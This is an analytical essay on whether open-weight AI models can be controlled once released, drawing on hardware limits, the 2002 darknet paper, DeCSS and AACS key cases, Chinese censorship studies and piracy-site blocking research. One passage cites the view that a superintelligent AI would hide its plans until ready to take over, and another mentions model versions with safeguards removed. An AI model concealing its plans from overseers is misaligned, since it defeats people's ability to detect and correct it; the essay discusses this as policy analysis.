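Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want to stop anyone from building an AI that is smarter than people. On the book's website, they propose making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight H100 chips without monitoring. They admit that something would be lost, but argue that setting the limit too low would only hamper a few people's projects, while setting it too high could lead to everyone's death. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so the limit would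 affect few hobbyists.

A limit of eight H100 chips leaves a large margin against large training runs. At 40% of their top speed, eight H100s do about 10^23 operations a year, so a training run of 10^25 operations would take a century. The margin would shrink as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after a little over four years, eight chips could produce the same result in about a year. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI won't always need so much computing power, and call for a ban on AI research as well. Without that ban, the number of permitted chips would have to keep falling.

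The limit would do much less to control models that people can already download. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is more than enough for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits per weight. Kimi K3 would fit only if it were compressed to less than 1.8 bits per weight, which would probably damage it badly. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't trying to recall either model, so this isn't a flaw in their plan. But one of the strictest proposals for controlling hardware would still let a wealthy individual run a model close to the best open ones of mid-2026.

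### Older chips, other makers and cheaper inference

No one can put a tamper-proof enclosure around chips already in other people's data centres. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can monitor existing chips, but only if their owners cooperate.

The older chips matter less for limiting the training of new models than for limiting the use of models already released. Suppose that the world's AI computing power doubles every year and that every new chip has a secure processor. After five years, the older chips would provide about 3% of the total even if all of them still worked. A company that had only those chips would fall far behind in training, but they would still run GLM-5.2 as fast as they do now.

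Extending these controls to other chipmakers is as much a political problem as a technical one. The United States can regulate AMD and Apple as well as Nvidia, but Huawei designs AI chips in China and has no reason to add a lock that the US government controls. FlexHEG's shared signatures are meant to solve this by giving rival governments equal control over the rules. Those governments would first have to reach an agreement, and China's has so far valued open-weight models partly because they help Chinese chipmakers.

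Falling costs weaken all these controls over time. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures from Stanford that Gomes cites. Hardware costs were falling by about 30% a year, which over 23 months comes to:

1 ÷ 0.7^(23/12) ≈ 2

Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of 140 must have come mostly from smaller models, better software and competition between providers, which chip controls would not prevent.

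The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming card could run open models as good as the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. It based this on benchmarks and warned that the real delay might be longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on such tests. If the same delay held, a gaming card would become able to run open models as good as the best hosted models of December 2026 sometime between June and December 2027. Controls on data-centre chips would then not stop one person from using those abilities at home, though they could still restrain someone who wanted to run thousands of copies.

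## The argument that published information cannot be suppressed

Many objections to controlling open-weight models rest on the claim that nobody can suppress information once it is public. People usually cite historical examples such as banned books, encryption software and pirated music. These examples support some conclusions much better than others.

### From copying to futility

The argument starts from premises that hardly anyone disputes. Copying a file costs almost nothing. Once thousands of people have a file, some of them will want to keep it and share it. No government can search every disk, and some governments won't want to. From this, people conclude that:

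- nobody can erase every copy
- a determined person can always get one
- restricting the file is therefore pointless

The earlier calculation of surviving copies supports the claim that nobody can erase them all. It does not by itself show that a determined person can always get one, because the last copy may be on the disk of someone who never mentions it. For a popular file, though, a determined person usually can.

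Even if both claims are true, concluding that restriction is pointless requires another premise, that a restriction is worthless unless it stops the most determined person. Few people would accept this premise about door locks or speed limits. Whether it holds for an AI model depends on what the restriction is supposed to prevent.

### The darknet

Four Microsoft engineers gave the argument its most careful form in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, were writing about songs, films and software. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share such files, from peer-to-peer programs to discs passed between friends, and they made three assumptions:

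1. Some users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

On these assumptions, once one expert breaks a lock, everyone else can download the result. Biddle and colleagues concluded that the darknet would survive, and advised companies to compete with it on convenience and price. They also thought that trying to make players reject unauthorised files would fail, partly because customers would prefer a player without the check.

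The paper's argument is narrower than its conclusion. It covers works sent to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people and excludes military, industrial and personal secrets. A model that a developer has shown only to a few partners would be closer to a secret.

The engineers also described lawyers' earlier successes against file sharing. Early collections of music on central servers disappeared after copyright owners sent threatening letters. Napster left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of them. Courts made Napster police that index, and users left as the choice of songs shrank. Gnutella had no central index, but most people downloaded without sharing, so a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files. Lawyers could therefore concentrate on the people running those computers.

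If lawyers closed every worldwide index, Biddle and colleagues expected people to go back to sharing with friends. Hits would still spread quickly because circles of friends overlap, but if the circles were isolated from one another, even weak copy protection would be "highly effective".

### DeCSS and a sixteen-byte key

One of the paper's examples of a broken lock was the encryption on DVDs. DeCSS, the program later at issue in *Corley*, removed that encryption and appeared on a mailing list in October 1999. That December the industry asked a California court for an order against 72 people who had posted the program. The industry could name only 21 and reserved the right to add more, up to 500, according to the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*. The court refused to issue an immediate order.

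In August 2000 a New York judge barred Corley's magazine from posting or linking to DeCSS. Nearly four weeks later, copies were still abundant. The magazine had replaced its links with a plain list of more than 200 addresses for readers to paste into a browser, according to Linux Today's *A bug in the legal code?*.

The defendants argued that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. The judge replied that a court can stop someone from burning a pasture even if a wildfire is heading towards it. He added that refusing an order for that reason would encourage defendants to spread a file as widely as possible before trial.

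The number of web pages offering DeCSS, a program for copying DVDs, fell over the 26 months around the lawsuit, although seven sites offered it throughout. By then it was obsolete, and people probably kept posting it mainly as a protest. The film studios had made DeCSS less common, but people could still copy DVDs with other programs.

The next generation of discs used a system called AACS. A 128-bit key that helped unlock most of them had been on a few websites for months before the consortium behind AACS began sending demand letters in spring 2007. Zuckerman (2007), in *Does the number have lesson for human rights activists*, reported that a Google search for the key by then returned 320,000 pages. Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, deleted posts containing the key until its users revolted and its founder gave in.

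Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) argued that if the industry couldn't stop people from sharing enormous video files, it had no hope of stopping a sixteen-byte number. This implies that large files are easier to stop, a point Zuckerman also made. He called the episode a perfect storm because the key was tiny, the people spreading it disliked copy protection, and each ran little risk, since the consortium couldn't sue thousands of people. Even so, Wikipedia's administrators got a similar flood of posts under control in about an hour.

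The AACS key was short enough that people printed it on T-shirts. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1,560 gigabytes, nearly 100 billion times as much as the key, so it can't be spread that way.

### When suppression backfires

In 2003 Barbra Streisand sued over a photograph of her house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, it had over 420,000, according to *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015). Such cases are a biased sample, because successful removals seldom make the news.

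China's block on Instagram in September 2014 gives a better idea of what usually happens. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, people there could post only through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic around the country's filters. The average number of daily users in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, or 53% of the earlier level.

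Hobbs and Roberts estimate that millions of people got a VPN because the government blocked Instagram. The VPN also let them reach everything else the government had blocked, which the researchers call a gateway effect, and many joined Twitter and Facebook or read banned political pages on Wikipedia. But Instagram lost nearly half its users and gained no new interest from the publicity. Hobbs and Roberts warn against concluding that censorship doesn't work in general.

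A sudden ban on a popular open-weight model might have a similar side effect. Programmers who had never used a peer-to-peer network might learn to use one to keep their model, and then come across versions with the safeguards removed. The effect would probably be weaker than with Instagram, because hosted models are a good substitute for most purposes and people don't need a particular model to reach their friends.

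### Censorship as a tax

Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that China's firewall serves the government well even though people can get around it. Most people don't care much about any particular piece of information and have plenty of other things to read, so a little extra time, expense or annoyance is enough to put them off. Roberts calls this "friction" and compares it to a tax.

A 2015 survey of city residents shows how well the firewall works. Of those surveyed, 60% had used the internet, and 52% of those users, or about 31% of the whole sample, knew that the firewall existed and could be bypassed. Only 5% of the sample had ever bypassed it, roughly one in six of those who knew they could. The rest of that group mostly said that it was inconvenient, that they didn't know how or that they had no reason to, and few mentioned fear.

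Hobbs and Roberts also compared mainland China with Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked. They estimated that 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong posted on Twitter each day, against 0.026% in mainland China, a 65-fold difference. Some of the difference is due to the popular Chinese alternatives that mainland users had, but Hong Kong users could join those too, so the firewall probably explains much of it.

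Friction works best when people don't notice it. In one of the experiments Roberts describes, readers who saw a notice that a page was blocked were more likely to keep looking for information on the topic. In a comparison of similar people, those whose posts had been deleted by censors were more likely to keep writing about the subject than those whose posts had stayed up. Friction also works badly in a crisis, when people want news enough to put up with the inconvenience.

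The success of China's firewall also depends on what its government wants. If 5% of city residents can read banned news and the rest don't bother, the government has largely prevented a mass movement. The same 5% may be far too many when the concern is would-be attackers getting a dangerous model.

### What blocking pirate sites did

Between 2012 and 2014, British courts ordered internet providers to block dozens of sites offering pirated films and television. The blocks left the pirated files online. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) measured the result by comparing heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all.

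When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, the most popular pirate site, its users moved to others or got a VPN, and legal viewing did not increase for long. But blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014 led affected users to watch less pirated video and use paid streaming services 7% to 12% more. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, Danaher, Smith and Telang estimated that the 2014 blocks reduced total piracy by 22% among users of the blocked sites and by 16% across all British internet users.

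The likely reason is that most pirates know more than one site, but few know as many as twenty. After dozens disappear, finding a replacement that works and doesn't carry malware takes effort, which makes legal services like Netflix more attractive.

A later study by some of the same researchers found that legal viewing rose by 3% to 8% after blocks in India and Brazil, although Brazilians also used the remaining pirate sites more. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* notes that these studies followed people for only a few months, and that two others found the effect wore off. The film industry's trade association helps fund the research centre behind the studies, though the researchers say it has no influence over their results.

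A ban on one open-weight model would be like the block on The Pirate Bay, because users could switch to the next-best model the same day. A ban on all the leading Chinese models would be more like blocking 53 piracy sites, with hosted models as the legal alternative, as Netflix was for films. A 16% drop in piracy helps film studios because they gain from each extra subscriber, but a similar drop in the use of banned models would do much less for a government trying to prevent a deadly attack.

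### How far weights resemble songs and films

In 2002 most people still used 56-kilobit-per-second modems. Biddle and colleagues thought file sharing was excellent for songs, but that people had to be very determined or very short of money to download a film. The table compares download times then with those for 2026 models on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

| File | Size | Connection | Download time |
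|---|---|---|---|
| Song, 2002 | 4 MB | Modem | 10 minutes |
| Film, 2002 | 700 MB | Modem | 28 hours |
| Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 100 megabits a second | 18 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits | 377 GB | 100 megabits a second | 8 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 100 megabits a second | 35 hours |

By this measure, Kimi K3 is about as hard to download as a film was in 2002, and the small Qwen model is not much harder than a song. The size of films stopped being a serious obstacle within a few years because connections got faster. Size may remain an obstacle for longer with models if they keep growing, but even then it won't stop an organised group.

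A bigger difference is the hardware required. Anyone who could download a song could play it, and Biddle and colleagues listed widely available players among the things a darknet needs. Kimi K3 needs a data-centre server. Somewhat smaller models can run on cheaper hardware. Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, mentions people running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers for fun, presumably very slowly.

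Distributing models also depends on fewer companies than sharing music did. Hugging Face and the companies that rent out access to large models would obey an order, as Biddle and colleagues expected companies to do when pirated music was found on their computers. A peer-to-peer network could replace them only if enough volunteers stored and uploaded terabytes of data.

Models also go out of date. People still listen to songs from 2002, but few will choose the best open model of 2026 once much better ones exist. This makes old copies less dangerous when attackers compete with defenders, because a software company can use a newer model to find and fix the flaws that an old one would find. Age doesn't make old copies less dangerous in biology, because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to explain it in 2036.

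Film studios don't have to worry that a stranger will independently make the same film, but someone else may well train an equivalent model. Muffett's own comparison of weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T controlled, illustrates this. Universities received the code under severe restrictions, but people largely ignored them and passed copies around. By his account, this "pointless hassle" still lasted from about 1975 to 1995 despite the leaked copies, and ended only when Linux, a free system written by other people, became a credible replacement.

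AI developers replace one another's models much faster than that. In Raschka's comparison, the leading open-weight model matched a proprietary one after 93 days. A ban on a particular model is therefore likely to lose its value when someone publishes an equivalent, even if the ban keeps most people from finding the original.

### If a restriction leaves 500 users

Suppose 10,000 people would use a model to do harm, and a restriction deters 95% of them, leaving 500. If each person would have used the model for a small fraud or to make fake sexual images of a classmate, the restriction prevents about 95% of the harm, which very few laws achieve.

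Now suppose that the danger is a single disaster, and that ten of the 10,000 people have both the skill and the desire to cause one. If the restriction deters those ten at the same rate as everyone else, the chance that it deters all of them is:

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

That would be well worth having. But people who are planning a disaster are probably more persistent than people who are curious about one. If each of the ten has only a 20% chance of giving up, the result is:

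0.2^10 ≈ 0.00001%, or one in ten million

The restriction still deters 95% of all users, but somebody able to cause the disaster almost certainly still gets access. Roberts's survey suggests that the people who get past such friction are those with the most skill and interest. Those who had got around the firewall were more likely to be young, politically aware and able to read English.

A restriction can therefore be very useful against common crimes but nearly useless against a rare catastrophe. Just Security similarly distinguishes between users. A government such as China's may already have powerful closed models, while a small group without state backing may depend on open ones, so the small group is the one a restriction might stop.

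### Waiting for a first serious incident

In August 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AI safety campaigners shouldn't use their political influence to seek a ban on open-weight models yet. He predicts that governments will eventually ban them anyway. He thinks the public is much more willing to react to a disaster than to pay to prevent one, so campaigners should push for early action only when waiting for the "first foreshock" of one would be too late.

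Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because the AI would hide its plans until it was ready. He thinks hacking doesn't meet it, because the government would act long before the internet collapsed, though criminals might do billions of dollars of damage first.

Bioterrorism is harder to judge. On Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not working for a state, the median number of deaths is zero. Alexander expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks somebody would then kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything. He acknowledges the best objection, that attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt one before AI makes attackers far more effective.

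Some made-up numbers show how much depends on speed. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times takes about nine doublings. Suppose that attempts using AI happen at random, once every two years on average. The chance of no attempt during those nine doublings is:

chance of no warning = e^(−0.5 × years)

If effectiveness doubles every six months, the nine doublings take four and a half years, and the chance of no warning is about 11%. If it doubles every month, the nine doublings take nine months, and the chance is about 69%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get the government's attention. Even so, politicians reacting to hacking might restrict only models that are good at hacking.

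A ban also can't withdraw the model used in the attack, or any better one released before the ban takes effect. If effectiveness doubles every six months and a law takes a year to pass, people will by then have models four times as effective as the one used in the attack. Waiting is safe only if the world can permanently cope with whatever models are public when the ban starts. That is plausible if progress is gradual, but much less so if a single release brings a large advance.

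Closed models are ahead of open ones, by about six months in Alexander's estimate, and this lead makes waiting somewhat safer. Tests of a hosted model could give the first warning before any open model is as capable. But a government would then have to act on test results without a real incident, and Alexander argues that governments seldom do.

### What a ban could achieve once people hold copies

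A ban could still prevent new releases, at least in countries that enforced it, so the models people already had would gradually fall behind. It could also end commercial hosting and make it riskier to share improvements openly. People would then rely less on a worldwide index and more on circles of friends, in the terms Biddle and colleagues used. The most popular models would still be easy to get from friends, but someone looking for an obscure version fine-tuned for a particular crime might never find it.

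A democratic government would have trouble using friction as quietly as China's does. It has to publish its laws and defend them in court, and people could use a list of banned models to learn which ones were worth looking for. It could reduce this problem by banning models above a certain capability level instead of naming them, though people would soon work out which models it meant.

Supporters of open weights can accept that recall is impossible and still favour some limits. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, would normally let developers publish, but agrees that release is effectively irreversible and could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. He would have a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the model would make a catastrophe much easier to cause, and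 that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country.

His test fits a model that nobody outside the company has yet. For GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, a government would have to ask how much it could still reduce the danger by making copies harder to find and run. The answer would differ for fraud and biological weapons.
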